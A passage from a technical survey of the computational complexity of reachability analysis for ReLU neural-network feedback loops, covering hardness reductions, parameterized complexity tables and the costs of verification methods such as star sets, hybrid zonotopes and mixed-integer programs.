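| (3, 4, 13) | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 3 |

In the second row, the nodes 1 and 21 are not connected. In the third row, no node has the label 3.

One step of a feedback loop can carry out this test, with the same plant as in the 3-SAT reduction. In the start set, every variable ranges from 1/2 to the largest label. The target requires the first variable to equal M and the others to be zero, so no start state is already in the target if there are at least two colours. k-step reachability is therefore W[1]-hard in the state dimension for k = L = 1. Since the output is either M or at most M − 1, a numerical tolerance smaller than 1 does not make the problem easier. Sparse connections do not help either, because each neuron in the reduction takes at most two state variables as input.

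This proof uses a single pass through one hidden layer, where n neurons can distinguish about n values of a variable. Each variable therefore encodes one choice among about n nodes, and many choices require many variables. The loop in the SUBSET-SUM proof can read the same variable over n steps, so a single variable can encode n choices.

With L hidden layers, the problem is W[L]-hard with the dimension as the parameter, so each additional layer raises the known lower bound by one level of the W-hierarchy. For L ≥ 2, Froese and colleagues use inputs that specify which variables of a Boolean formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes this choice, and the later layers evaluate the formula's alternating levels of "and" and "or".

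For one hidden layer there is also an upper bound. The problem is in W[P], a class between the W-hierarchy and XP, because a certificate can identify a region by d + 1 of its corners, each of which is the intersection of d hyperplanes. The average of suitably chosen corners lies inside the region. (For unbounded regions, the proof adds the sides of a very large box.) With 1,000 neurons and three state variables, this takes 12 indices of about ten bits each, compared with 1,000 bits for the activation pattern of all the neurons. Froese and colleagues leave the problem's exact position open, including whether it lies in any fixed level of the W-hierarchy.

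### A question that avoids enumeration

Some questions about a ReLU layer do not require time n^d. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) show how to decide whether a single ReLU layer is *injective*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, in time (d+1)^d times a polynomial. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension, although it is coNP-complete.

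Their algorithm uses the known criterion that, after a change that removes the constants, a layer is injective if and only if the weight vectors of the active neurons span the whole space at every input. The algorithm looks for an input where they do not. It keeps a list of neurons that it assumes are active and uses linear programming to test whether all neurons outside the span of this list can be off at the same time. If they can, it has found such an input. Otherwise, at least one of them must be active at any input still under consideration, and Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, guarantees that trying d + 1 of them covers all cases. Each choice adds a new independent direction, so a branch ends after at most d choices. For d = 3, there are at most 4^3 = 64 combinations, regardless of the number of neurons.

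Reachability offers no comparable measure of progress, because whether a trajectory reaches the target depends on the neurons' output values as well as the directions of their weight vectors. The advantage of injectivity also disappears in deeper networks. Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks with two hidden layers, deciding whether the function is not injective is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension.

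## Network size, and which parameters must grow together

If the horizon and the neuron count are both small, k-step reachability is easy in any state dimension. A small network alone does not make the problem easy, since with the horizon given in unary it is NP-complete even for one fixed loop with five state variables. Over a fixed horizon, hard instances need either growing depth, or growing width together with growing state dimension.

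### Trying every activation pattern

One can decide k-step reachability by solving a linear program for each arrival step t and each of the 2^(tN) activation patterns over t steps. There are fewer than 2 · 2^(kN) programs, and each can be solved in polynomial time, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in kN.

The state dimension affects only the size of each program. A network with ten neurons has 1,024 patterns per step, whether it reads two state variables or 10,000. The product kN matters much more. At a thousand programs per second, checking the patterns for the last step takes about 17 minutes if kN = 20 and about 36,000 years if kN = 50.

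Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The 3-SAT reduction for a single step needs only 2v + m neurons for a formula with v variables and m clauses. By the sparsification lemma, 3-SAT remains hard under the hypothesis even if m is at most a constant times v. An algorithm that took time 2^(o(kN)) times a polynomial would therefore refute the hypothesis. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* shows that, under the same hypothesis, no algorithm can test whether a layer of n neurons is injective in time 2^(o(n+d)).

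### One fixed network can be hard

If N is fixed and k grows, the number of patterns is exponential in k. The SUBSET-SUM reduction does not rule out a better algorithm for this case, because the map that Bazille and colleagues construct has separate pieces for every number in the instance, so the network grows along with k.

Reachability with a unary horizon is NP-complete even for one fixed loop with d = 5 and L = 3. The proof uses the loop from the section on binary horizons, which simulates a nondeterministic Turing machine. Here the machine decides 3-SAT in polynomial time, so its time limit, which serves as the horizon k, is short enough to write in unary. Only k and the start segment depend on the formula.

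Such a network need not be enormous. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) gives a network of 259 units that simulates a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols. An earlier construction by Siegelmann and Sontag used 886 units. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the network, because they count the units of a general recurrent network and leave out the neurons that reject invalid start states.

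*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that bounded-horizon reachability is NP-complete for a unary horizon and NEXPTIME-complete for a binary one, for networks that map the cube [0, 1]^4 to itself and have only four neurons per layer. The start set fixes two of the four variables at zero and confines a third to an interval that identifies the machine's initial state. The proof builds a new network for each machine, keeping the width and dimension at four while the depth grows polynomially with the length of the machine's description.

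A growing horizon alone does not make the problem hard. If the loop, the start set and the target are all fixed, then either no trajectory ever reaches the target, or one first does so at some step t₀ and the answer for horizon k is yes exactly when k ≥ t₀. Comparing k with a constant is easy, even though no algorithm can find t₀ for every loop. In the hard instances, the numbers that describe the start set must therefore get longer as the horizon grows.

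### Depth within a single step

Writing out k steps of the fixed loop produces one network with about 3k hidden layers, all of the same bounded width. Its only free input is the position on the start segment, and a few extra neurons can reduce the target condition to a single output. Reachability in a single pass through a network is therefore NP-hard for bounded width and d = 1 if the depth can grow. If the depth is bounded and the width can grow, the problem is in P for fixed d and NP-hard for growing d. If both width and depth are bounded, so is N, and a constant number of linear programs decides a single step.

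Froese and colleagues prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a network with one input can output a positive value is NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t when parameterized by the number of layers ℓ. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in time g(ℓ) · s^(o(ℓ)), where s is the input length and g is any function.

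The proof reduces from the problem of finding a satisfying assignment of a Boolean formula that makes exactly r of the n variables true. The input x is a whole number with r digits in base n, and each digit is the number of a true variable. With ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and r = 3, the input 274 makes variables 2, 7 and 4 true.

The first hidden layer finds the leading digit by counting how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input has reached. For a threshold c, it uses two neurons to form the step function

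max(0, 2(x − c) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − c)),

which is 1 for x ≥ c and 0 for x ≤ c − 1/2. For x = 274, the steps at 100 and 200 have value 1 and the others 0, so their sum is 2. Subtracting 200 leaves 74, from which the next layer reads the 7, and so on. Extra neurons carry the digits that earlier layers have read. After r layers, the digits enter a network with t hidden layers that evaluates a formula with t alternating levels of "and" and "or".

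The input is a real number, so it can fall on the slope of a step. For x = 199.75, the step at 200 has the value 1/2, and the digits are 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5, which do not correspond to any variables. This causes no error, because the formula network has a positive output for some list of real numbers only if the formula has a solution of the required kind.

A loop with k = d = 1 can carry out this test. Let the start set be the interval from 0 to n^r − 1, and let the plant replace the state by minus the network's output. The target must be closed, so it cannot be the set of all negative states. But if the network's output is positive somewhere on this interval, the bounds on the size of solutions to linear programs imply that it is at least 2^(−q) somewhere on it, where q is polynomial in the input length. The target can therefore be x ≤ −2^(−q).

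Froese and colleagues also prove an upper bound for networks with one input, placing the problem in W[P] with ℓ as the parameter. Here each linear region is an interval, and a further layer can cut it only where one of that layer's neurons switches. Two choices of neuron per hidden layer therefore identify the interval. With three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, this takes about 60 bits, compared with 3,000 for the full activation pattern.

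The digits can be divided among several inputs, so a choice of 36 variables can use one input and 36 reading layers, or six inputs and six layers. Froese and colleagues use balanced cases like the second to show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time g(ℓ, d) · s^(o((ℓ+d)²)). In particular, the exponent cannot be proportional to the sum of depth and dimension. In this sense, the exponent Ld obtained by enumerating linear regions cannot be substantially improved.

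### From layers to steps

These results allow each layer to have different weights. A loop applies the same weights at every step and passes only d numbers to the next step. The digit-reading network violates both conditions. Its thresholds change from hundreds to tens to units, but this is easily fixed by multiplying the remainder by n after each digit. The stored digits are harder to handle. If each one becomes a state variable, the state dimension grows with the number of digits, so the reduction proves nothing about fixed d.

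Schilling and Zimmermann also need a larger state when they replace hidden layers with extra steps, because the state then has to store every layer's results. A single 1 cycles through seven more variables, so that reaching the target counts only at every seventh step.

The obstacle disappears if later steps need only a running total. r-SUM is the problem of deciding whether r of n given whole numbers, with repetition allowed, add up to B. It is W[1]-hard with r as the parameter, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm solves it in time g(r) · s^(o(r)). Froese and colleagues do not treat loops, so the full reduction appears below.

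Let the numbers be A₀, …, A₍ₙ₋₁₎. The state has three variables: g stores the choices as digits in base β = 2n − 1, s is the running total, and p is a penalty. The digit 2a stands for the choice of Aₐ, so the next choice is Aₐ if g lies between 2a/β and (2a+1)/β. Neighbouring intervals have gaps between them. Each step applies

g ← βg − D(g),  s ← s + V(g),  p ← p + E(g).

On the interval for Aₐ, D is 2a, V is Aₐ and E is 0. Across each gap, D and V change linearly from one value to the next, while E rises from 0 to a peak at the midpoint and falls back to 0. All three functions have breakpoints only at the ends and midpoints of the n − 1 gaps, so one hidden layer with 3(n − 1) neurons computes them. Initially s = p = 0 and g is anywhere from 0 to 1. The target is s = B and p = 0, and the horizon is r.

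If r numbers add up to B, their digits define a start state that reaches the target. Conversely, a trajectory that reaches the target must have added one of the given numbers at every step, because the penalty excludes any trajectory that enters a gap, as in the Turing machine simulation. Adding a large constant to every number and r times that constant to B excludes sums of fewer than r numbers.

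For the numbers 4, 7 and 9 with r = 2, the base is 5 and the gaps lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The sum 16 is possible and the sum 15 is not. (The table omits the large constant, which this example does not need.)

| Target sum B | g at the start | Added at step 1 | g after step 1 | Added at step 2 | Total s | Penalty p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.56 | 7 | 0.8 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
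| 15 | 0.7 | 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 15 | 0.1 |

In the second row, g starts in the middle of a gap, and the loop adds 8, which is not on the list. The total is right, but the penalty keeps the state out of the target.

For d = 3 and L = 1, k-step reachability is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the horizon k, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the running time must have k in the exponent of the input length. The precision need not be extreme when the horizon is short. For example, with 100 numbers and five choices, g takes about 38 bits.

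With only one state variable (d = 1), the number of layers and the number of steps k affect the complexity of reachability differently, because a layer can pass many values to the next layer while a step passes only one number to the next step. The interval method decides reachability in time polynomial in k when the number of layers is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard even for a single step when it is not.

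### Every combination of the parameters

The following table covers all 16 combinations for a region start, a unary horizon and exact arithmetic. "Fixed" means bounded by a constant, "free" means the parameter may grow with the instance, and "any" means the class is the same in both cases. A fixed N also bounds L, since every hidden layer has at least one neuron.

| k | d | N | L | Class | Reason |
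|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | any | fixed | any | P | A constant number of activation patterns |
| free | any | fixed | any | NP-complete | One fixed loop simulates a machine that decides 3-SAT |
| fixed | fixed | free | fixed | P | At most about n^(kLd) linear regions |
| fixed | fixed | free | free | NP-complete | Successive layers read the digits of one input, even for k = d = 1 |
| fixed | free | free | fixed | NP-complete | 3-SAT reduction with k = L = 1 |
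| fixed | free | free | free | NP-complete | Includes the two cases above |
| free | any | free | any | NP-complete | SUBSET-SUM reduction with d = L = 2 |

An entry of "NP-complete" means the problem is hard for some fixed values of the parameters, but not for all. With d = 1 and fixed L, the problem is in P even for a free horizon. For fixed N, the proof above needs five state variables, so it leaves the cases with two to four open.

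The two "P" entries differ in whether the degree of the polynomial depends on the fixed parameters. It does not when k and N are fixed, but when k, d and L are fixed and N is free, all three appear in the exponent. The problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by any one of these three, even with the other two constant, so none can be removed from the exponent unless FPT = W[1].

When k and L are fixed, the problem is hard only if width and dimension grow together, because it is in P if either one is also fixed. The two need not grow at the same rate. If N is O(log s), where s is the input length, there are only polynomially many activation patterns. If d is O(log s), enumerating the regions takes s^(O(log s)) time. If the problem were NP-complete in this second case, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

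### Two-level lattice controllers

Restricting the architecture can remove the depth from the exponent. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, consider affine plants whose controller has the form

f(x) = max over groups j of ( min over i in group j of ℓᵢ(x) ),

where ℓ₁, …, ℓ_q are affine functions and there are M groups. The tent map, for example, is the minimum of 2x and 2 − 2x. A controller with several outputs has one such lattice for each.

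A ReLU network that computes the minima and maxima pair by pair needs about log₂ q + log₂ M levels, or ten for q = M = 32. But the number of linear regions does not depend on the number of levels. Two affine functions can change their order only on the hyperplane where they are equal. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the state space into cells, and within each cell the order of the q functions is constant, so the lattice always selects the same one. For q = 32 and d = 2, there are 496 lines and at most 123,257 cells.

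For a controller with m outputs and a fixed dimension d, Ferlez and Shoukry show that the states reachable in one step form a union of at most O(m^d q^(2d)/d!) polytopes, and that an algorithm can compute this union in polynomial time. The polynomial's degree is high because describing each polytope by inequalities contributes a factor (mq)^(2^(d+1)), which is an eighth power for d = 2 and a 128th power for d = 6. Computing only the smallest box around the reachable set avoids this factor, since 2d linear programs per cell are enough. One linear program per cell is enough to decide whether a given target is reachable in one step.

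The theorem assumes a fixed dimension and a single step, and both assumptions are necessary unless P = NP. For the dimension, the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. The variables range between 0 and 1, and each clause with literals a, b and c becomes a group whose minimum is min(1 − a, 1 − b, 1 − c). The lattice equals 0 if and only if every clause contains a literal equal to 1, so it can reach 0 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. It needs only two affine functions per variable, so one-step reachability is NP-hard when d can grow. By contrast, deciding whether the output can be at least some number h is easy in any dimension. This only requires finding one group whose functions can all be at least h at the same time, which takes M linear programs.

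Every continuous piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces has a lattice form. The controller of the fixed loop that simulates a Turing machine therefore has one, and reachability with this lattice controller is NP-complete when the number of steps is given in unary. The controller of the r-SUM loop also has a lattice form of polynomial size, because it depends only on g and has few pieces.

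Ferlez and Shoukry's tool L-TLLBox approximates the reachable set over several steps by enclosing it in a box after each step and starting the next step from that box. To compute a box, it divides the current states into ever smaller cubes until the controller's output hardly varies within each one. It bounds the output with another tool, FastBATLLNN, which only has to check whether each affine function is above or below a given limit. This check takes q hyperplanes instead of one for each pair of functions, which halves the main exponent from 2d to d. The final box contains every reachable state but may contain others, so the method can prove safety but cannot decide every instance.

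One experiment compared L-TLLBox with NNV, a general verification tool, on 40 lattice networks with two state variables and one output, ten for each of the sizes q = M = 8, 16, 24 and 32. Each network had a randomly generated plant. Both tools had up to four days on one processor core to analyse three steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems. NNV, in its approximate mode, finished the ten smallest and one of size 16.

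On the problems that both tools finished, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster than NNV. For the network of size 16, it took 25 seconds, while NNV took about 139,000 seconds (more than a day and a half). L-TLLBox's final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so they were sometimes looser. NNV received the networks in an ordinary fully connected format, so the experiment measures how much a tool gains from using the lattice structure. The experiment covered only two dimensions and three steps, so it provides little evidence about larger systems.

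Ferlez and Shoukry argue that designing controllers in lattice form loses no generality, since lattices can represent every function that a ReLU network computes. However, the lattice can be much larger than the network. Thirty layers of two neurons each can apply the tent map 30 times, but the lattice form needs a separate affine function for each of the 2^30 pieces. The polynomial bound for lattices is therefore useful for controllers designed as lattices, but not for converting arbitrary deep networks.

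### Convex networks

Froese and colleagues mention input-convex networks as another architecture that might avoid the hardness. In these networks, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues show that the L₁ Lipschitz constant of such a network, one measure of its sensitivity, can be computed in polynomial time for any depth and dimension.

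Convexity helps with reachability in one direction, when the question is whether the output can be at most h. One can then replace each equation y = max(0, z) by the inequalities y ≥ z and y ≥ 0, which gives a linear program that doesn't need an activation pattern. This program may overestimate the output but never underestimates it, so any solution gives a start state whose true output is at most h.

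This extends to k steps if A, B and the first layer's weights are also non-negative. A larger state then leads to a larger next state, so an overestimate at one step remains an overestimate at the next. If the target consists of upper limits on the state variables, k + 1 linear programs decide reachability, however large d, N and L are.

If the target consists of lower limits, the problem is NP-hard even for one step. The start set can include a variable x and its negation 1 − x as separate state variables and require the literals of each clause to add up to at least 1. The neurons max(0, x − 1/2) and max(0, (1 − x) − 1/2) then add up to the distance of x from 1/2, so the single-step 3-SAT reduction works as before. A controller of this kind is therefore easy to check if the danger is that a quantity falls too low, but can be hard to check if it might rise too high.

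## How verification algorithms pay for each parameter

Trying every activation pattern can require solving 2^(kN) linear programs, but many neurons keep the same sign for all the states that an algorithm has to consider. Exact algorithms search only over the remaining neurons, and their worst-case running time is exponential in the number of those neurons. Over-approximating algorithms avoid the search by computing a set somewhat larger than the true reachable set. Each step then takes time polynomial in d and N, but later steps can magnify the error. Removing the error by splitting the start set into cells can require a number of cells exponential in kd.

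| Method | What grows with the horizon | Worst-case cost | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star sets | Number of sets | Up to 2^(kN) sets | Safe, unsafe |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Size of one set | A final query with up to kN binary choices | Safe, unsafe |
| Unrolled mixed-integer program | Size of one program | Up to kN binary choices | Safe, unsafe |
| Over-approximation, no splitting | Error | k computations, each polynomial in d and N | Safe, undecided |
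| Over-approximation, uniform splitting | Number of cells | About g^(kd) cells if the error grows by a factor g per step | Safe, undecided |

### Star sets

A *star set* consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_p v_p, where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the start set is a box, the α's can be the d coordinates of the start state. The exact algorithm moves the set through the loop as follows.

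1. **Affine layers.** The algorithm applies the layer's affine map to the centre and the directions. The inequalities stay the same, which makes this operation cheaper than for a polytope stored as inequalities on the points themselves, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out.
2. **Neurons.** Two linear programs find the smallest and largest value of the neuron's weighted sum z on the set. If z cannot be negative, nothing changes. If z cannot be positive, the output is 0. Otherwise the set splits in two. In the account of *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023), the part with z ≤ 0 has this coordinate projected to zero, and the part with z ≥ 0 stays as it is.
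3. **The plant.** The next state is an affine function of the current state and the control input, so it is again a star set in the same α's.
4. **The target.** One linear program per star checks whether the star meets the target.

For the one-neuron loop x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 4 max(0, x(t) − 1/2), let the start states be the star x = α with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1/4. After two steps the star is x = 4α. In the third step the neuron's weighted sum, 4α − 1/2, can have either sign, so the star splits at α = 1/8 into x = 8α and x = 2 − 8α, one for each of the loop's two linear regions over three steps. Because α is the start state, intersecting each star with the target also gives every start state that reaches the target at step three.

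The state and the control input depend on the same α's, so the algorithm never pairs a state with another state's control input. According to *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool of that name, this removes the rapidly growing error of an earlier method based on polyhedra.

The computation grows because stars split. A layer of n neurons can split one star into 2^n, and each star at step t can have up to tN additional inequalities. In the experiments of *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the actual number of sets depended on the volume of the input set, since a larger set is more likely to lie on both sides of a neuron's boundary. A small start set can therefore pass through many steps with few splits, but if the loop stretches the set, later steps cause more splits.

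### Hybrid zonotopes

An algorithm can also keep all the branches in a single object. A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In a *hybrid zonotope*, some of the factors are binary, restricted to the values −1 and 1, and linear equations may relate the factors. With b binary factors, it represents a union of up to 2^b convex sets.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) describes the graph of one ReLU with four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations. A third equation connects the neuron to the layer before it. Each step of the loop therefore adds 4N continuous factors, N binary factors and d + 3N equations. For three state variables, 50 neurons and 100 steps, the total is 20,000 continuous factors, 5,000 binary factors and 15,300 equations. The description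 of the network does not depend on the start set, so a verifier can compute it once and reuse it, as long as the states stay within a box chosen in advance.

Ortiz and colleagues contrast this linear growth with the exponential growth of star sets. The comparison is correct for the size of the description, but deciding whether the set meets the target still requires solving a mixed-integer program with up to 5,000 binary variables. The method moves the hard computation from building the set to querying it. Unless P = NP, no exact method can make both steps fast, because that would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

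The size also grows linearly if the algorithm works backwards from the target. The exact set of start states in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) needs N binary factors per step, plus those that describe the permitted states. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) handles both directions with one set of pairs (start state, state at step t). Restricting the first component to the start set gives the reachable states, and restricting the second to the target gives the start states that reach it. The loops in this paper consist of recurrent networks, which also carry internal memory from step to step. Only neurons whose ReLU input can be positive or negative add binary factors.

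### Unrolling into a mixed-integer program

A verifier can also skip the sets and write all k steps into one program. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard encoding for each neuron. Suppose the weighted sum z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. The output y and a binary variable b then satisfy

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b),  y ≤ u·b.

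For b = 1, the first and third inequalities give y = z. For b = 0, the second and fourth give y = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. If z cannot change sign within its bounds, a single linear equation replaces the inequalities and the binary variable.

Solvers search over the binary variables by *branch and bound*:

1. Let every b take any value from 0 to 1 and solve the resulting linear program. If it has no solution, the loop has no trajectory into the target.
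2. If it has a solution in which every b is 0 or 1, this solution is a successful trajectory.
3. Otherwise choose a neuron whose b is a fraction, create one subproblem with b = 0 and one with b = 1, and treat each in the same way.

If U neuron evaluations are *unsettled*, meaning that their bounds allow both signs, the search solves fewer than 2^(U+1) linear programs, where U is at most kN. One of Akinwande and colleagues' examples is a car with four state variables and a 500-neuron controller, run for 50 steps. An unrolled program for it could contain 25,000 binary variables for the network alone. The car's start box is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in steering angle and speed, so many of these neurons may be settled, at least in the early steps. The car's motion is nonlinear, and enclosing it between piecewise linear bounds adds more binary variables.

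SMT solvers, such as Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, make the same on-or-off choices but combine linear arithmetic with a search over logical conditions. Reluplex chooses whether a neuron is on or off only after repeated attempts to repair the neuron's values have failed. In the worst case, the number of choices is the same.

### Why bounds loosen at later steps

The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. In the one-neuron loop, it adds the range of 2x to the range of the control input as if the two could vary independently. The following table starts from the interval [0.64, 0.66].

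| Step t | True range of x(t) | Interval bounds | Neuron in fact | Neuron according to the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.66 | on | on |
| 1 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.76 | on | on |
| 2 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.24 to 0.96 | on | unsettled |
| 3 | 0.72 to 0.88 | −1.36 to 1.92 | on | unsettled |
| 4 | 0.24 to 0.56 | −8.4 to 3.84 | unsettled | unsettled |

While the neuron is on, the true map is 2 − 2x, which doubles the width of the interval. Interval arithmetic adds the widths of 2x and 4(x − 1/2), so its result is six times as wide as the input. By step 2 the bounds no longer show that the neuron is on, so the program includes an unnecessary binary variable.

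Loose bounds also make the solver's search less effective when a neuron really is unsettled. When b may be a fraction, the encoding allows every pair (z, y) in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has area −lu/2. At step 4, the true range gives an area of 0.0078, while the interval bounds give about 15. The larger triangle admits many false solutions, so the solver must branch more before it can discard a subproblem.

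Finding the tightest possible bounds for one layer of n neurons requires solving 2n mixed-integer programs, which Zhang and Xu say quickly becomes intractable as n increases. They instead use CROWN, which bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input. Looser bounds can add binary factors, but the final set remains exact because these factors still describe each unsettled neuron correctly.

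To limit the search, Zhang and Xu set a maximum number of binary factors. They rank the unsettled neurons of all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, treat those with the largest areas exactly, and replace the others with their triangles. If the maximum is at least the number of unsettled neurons, the result is exact. A lower maximum gives sets that are larger but easier to query.

Each replacement turns a binary factor into a continuous one. For one formulation, *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) shows that replacing every binary factor gives the smallest convex set that contains the reachable states. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can produce such a formulation in polynomial time for every loop. If one could, linear programming would find the largest reachable value of a state variable in polynomial time, and in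 the one-step reduction from 3-SAT, that value determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

### Over-approximating one step at a time

An over-approximating algorithm, like Ferlez and Shoukry's L-TLLBox, encloses the states after each step in a simple shape, such as a box, and starts the next step from that shape. If a shape touches the target, the algorithm cannot determine whether a real trajectory reaches the target or the overlap comes only from the added error. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues accept this incompleteness in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) because such methods scale to large networks, while complete methods often require too much computation.

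**Boxes.** Interval arithmetic needs one pass through the network, so its running time is proportional to the number of weights. It loses every relation between the state and the control input, which caused the sixfold growth in the table.

**Linear bounds.** Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, enclose the control input between two linear functions of the state and substitute them into the plant's equation. Maximising and minimising each state variable over the current set then takes 2d linear programs in d variables. In the table's example, this method is exact for the first four steps because the neuron is on throughout each interval. At step 4, x is between 0.24 and 0.56, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1875(x − 0.24). The method therefore gives a range of 0.48 to 1.12 for x(5), while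 the true range is 0.48 to 1.

**Zonotopes and star sets.** A zonotope passes through affine maps without error. At an unsettled neuron, the algorithm encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram, which adds one new factor, so the description grows by at most N factors per step. The approximate star method uses the triangle instead. It keeps a single star set, but *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) notes, for image networks, that the number of variables and inequalities increases. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a *relaxed* version, which estimates some of the neurons' bounds instead of solving linear programs for them. This reduces computation but makes the set larger.

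The output y of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = yz. Hu and colleagues add up weighted versions of these conditions and one condition for every pair of neurons, then use a semidefinite program to find weights that give a tight enclosure. The unknowns form matrices with about d + N rows, and 50 neurons give 1,225 pairs. If the enclosure is a polytope, the user has to choose the directions of its faces. Hu and colleagues consider this prohibitively hard in high dimensions and recommend ellipsoids there. Everett and colleagues use linear programs, which give looser sets but take much less computation, and they use some of the time saved to split the start set.

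An over-approximation may still have to branch if the controller selects from a list of commands. Clavière and colleagues study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses one of five turn rates every second. If the enclosure of the network's outputs is consistent with several turn rates, the analysis has to follow each one. Over 20 seconds there are 5^20 (about 10^14) sequences of turn rates, although most may be impossible.

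### How the error grows, and what splitting costs

Even a loop without neurons can produce a large error. Consider the plant

x₁(t+1) = (x₁(t) − x₂(t))/2,  x₂(t+1) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t))/2,

which turns a square by 45 degrees and shrinks it. The smallest upright box around the turned square is exactly as large as the original square. A method that draws a new box at every step therefore finds no shrinkage at all, while the true square halves its side length every two steps. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times too wide. This is an instance of the *wrapping effect*, the growth that comes from enclosing an enclosure again and again.

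Splitting the start set into cells reduces the error because each cell is smaller and more neurons are settled within it. The algorithm analyses every cell separately and combines the results. Suppose the error is proportional to the width of the cell and grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Over 20 steps it grows by a factor of 1.2^20, or about 38, so the algorithm has to divide every axis into about 38 parts to undo this growth.

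| State dimension d | Cells | One-step computations over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | about 770 |
| 2 | about 1,500 | about 29,000 |
| 3 | about 56,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 6 | about 3 billion | about 64 billion |

In general, a growth factor of g per step leads to g^(kd) cells. The horizon k and the dimension d multiply in the exponent, as they do in the bound on the number of linear regions. The number of neurons affects g and the resources each computation needs, but it does not appear in the formula itself.

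This is a worst-case estimate for uniform splitting. An algorithm can split only the cells that appear to reach the target, or only the axes that contribute most to the error. The error may shrink faster than the cell's width, because the neurons cause no error once they are all settled. If the loop contracts strongly enough, even the enclosures shrink, and the algorithm does not need to split any cells.

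Splitting can require a lot of computation even in three dimensions. In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) verified a ground robot whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. The splitting method needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells, with the finest division along the heading, which required 33,696 one-step computations over 52 steps. Rober and How found this division by trial and error.

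### Several steps in one query

A verifier can reduce the wrapping effect by treating several steps as one query. It writes the equations of m steps into a single program and encloses only the final states in a box. In the rotating example, two steps turn the set by 90 degrees and halve its side length, so a two-step query gives an exact box. The literature calls one-step queries *concrete* and multi-step queries *symbolic*. Both also exist for backward analysis, where *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the same build-up of error when each one-step result feeds into the next.

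If each query is solved with mixed-integer programs, as in Akinwande and colleagues' method, a box requires 2d programs, each with up to mN unsettled neurons. The full horizon requires k/m such queries. The next table uses d = 6, N = 50 and k = 20, and assumes that each new box multiplies the error by 1.2, however many steps the query covers.

| Steps per query m | Programs per cell | Binary choices per program, at most | Growth of the error | Cells needed to undo it |
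|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 50 | 38 | about 3 billion |
| 5 | 48 | 250 | 2.1 | about 80 |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 3 |

(The programs in the table compute the box at the end of each query. Checking the states in between takes additional, shorter queries.)

Longer queries thus replace spatial splitting, whose computation time is exponential in the dimension, with a search over neurons, whose computation time is exponential in mN. They suit systems with many state variables and small networks, while short queries and more cells are often better for systems with few state variables and a large network. Akinwande and colleagues say scalability is the main difficulty with symbolic queries, and they reduce it by omitting equations that cannot affect the state variable in question.

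Linear bounds also allow multi-step queries and need no search over neurons, but a query over t steps contains t copies of the loop's equations. Bounding each of the first k states directly from the start set therefore takes k(k+1)/2 copies in total, or 1,378 for 52 steps. The bounds also loosen as a query passes through more unsettled neurons, because each one adds relaxation error.

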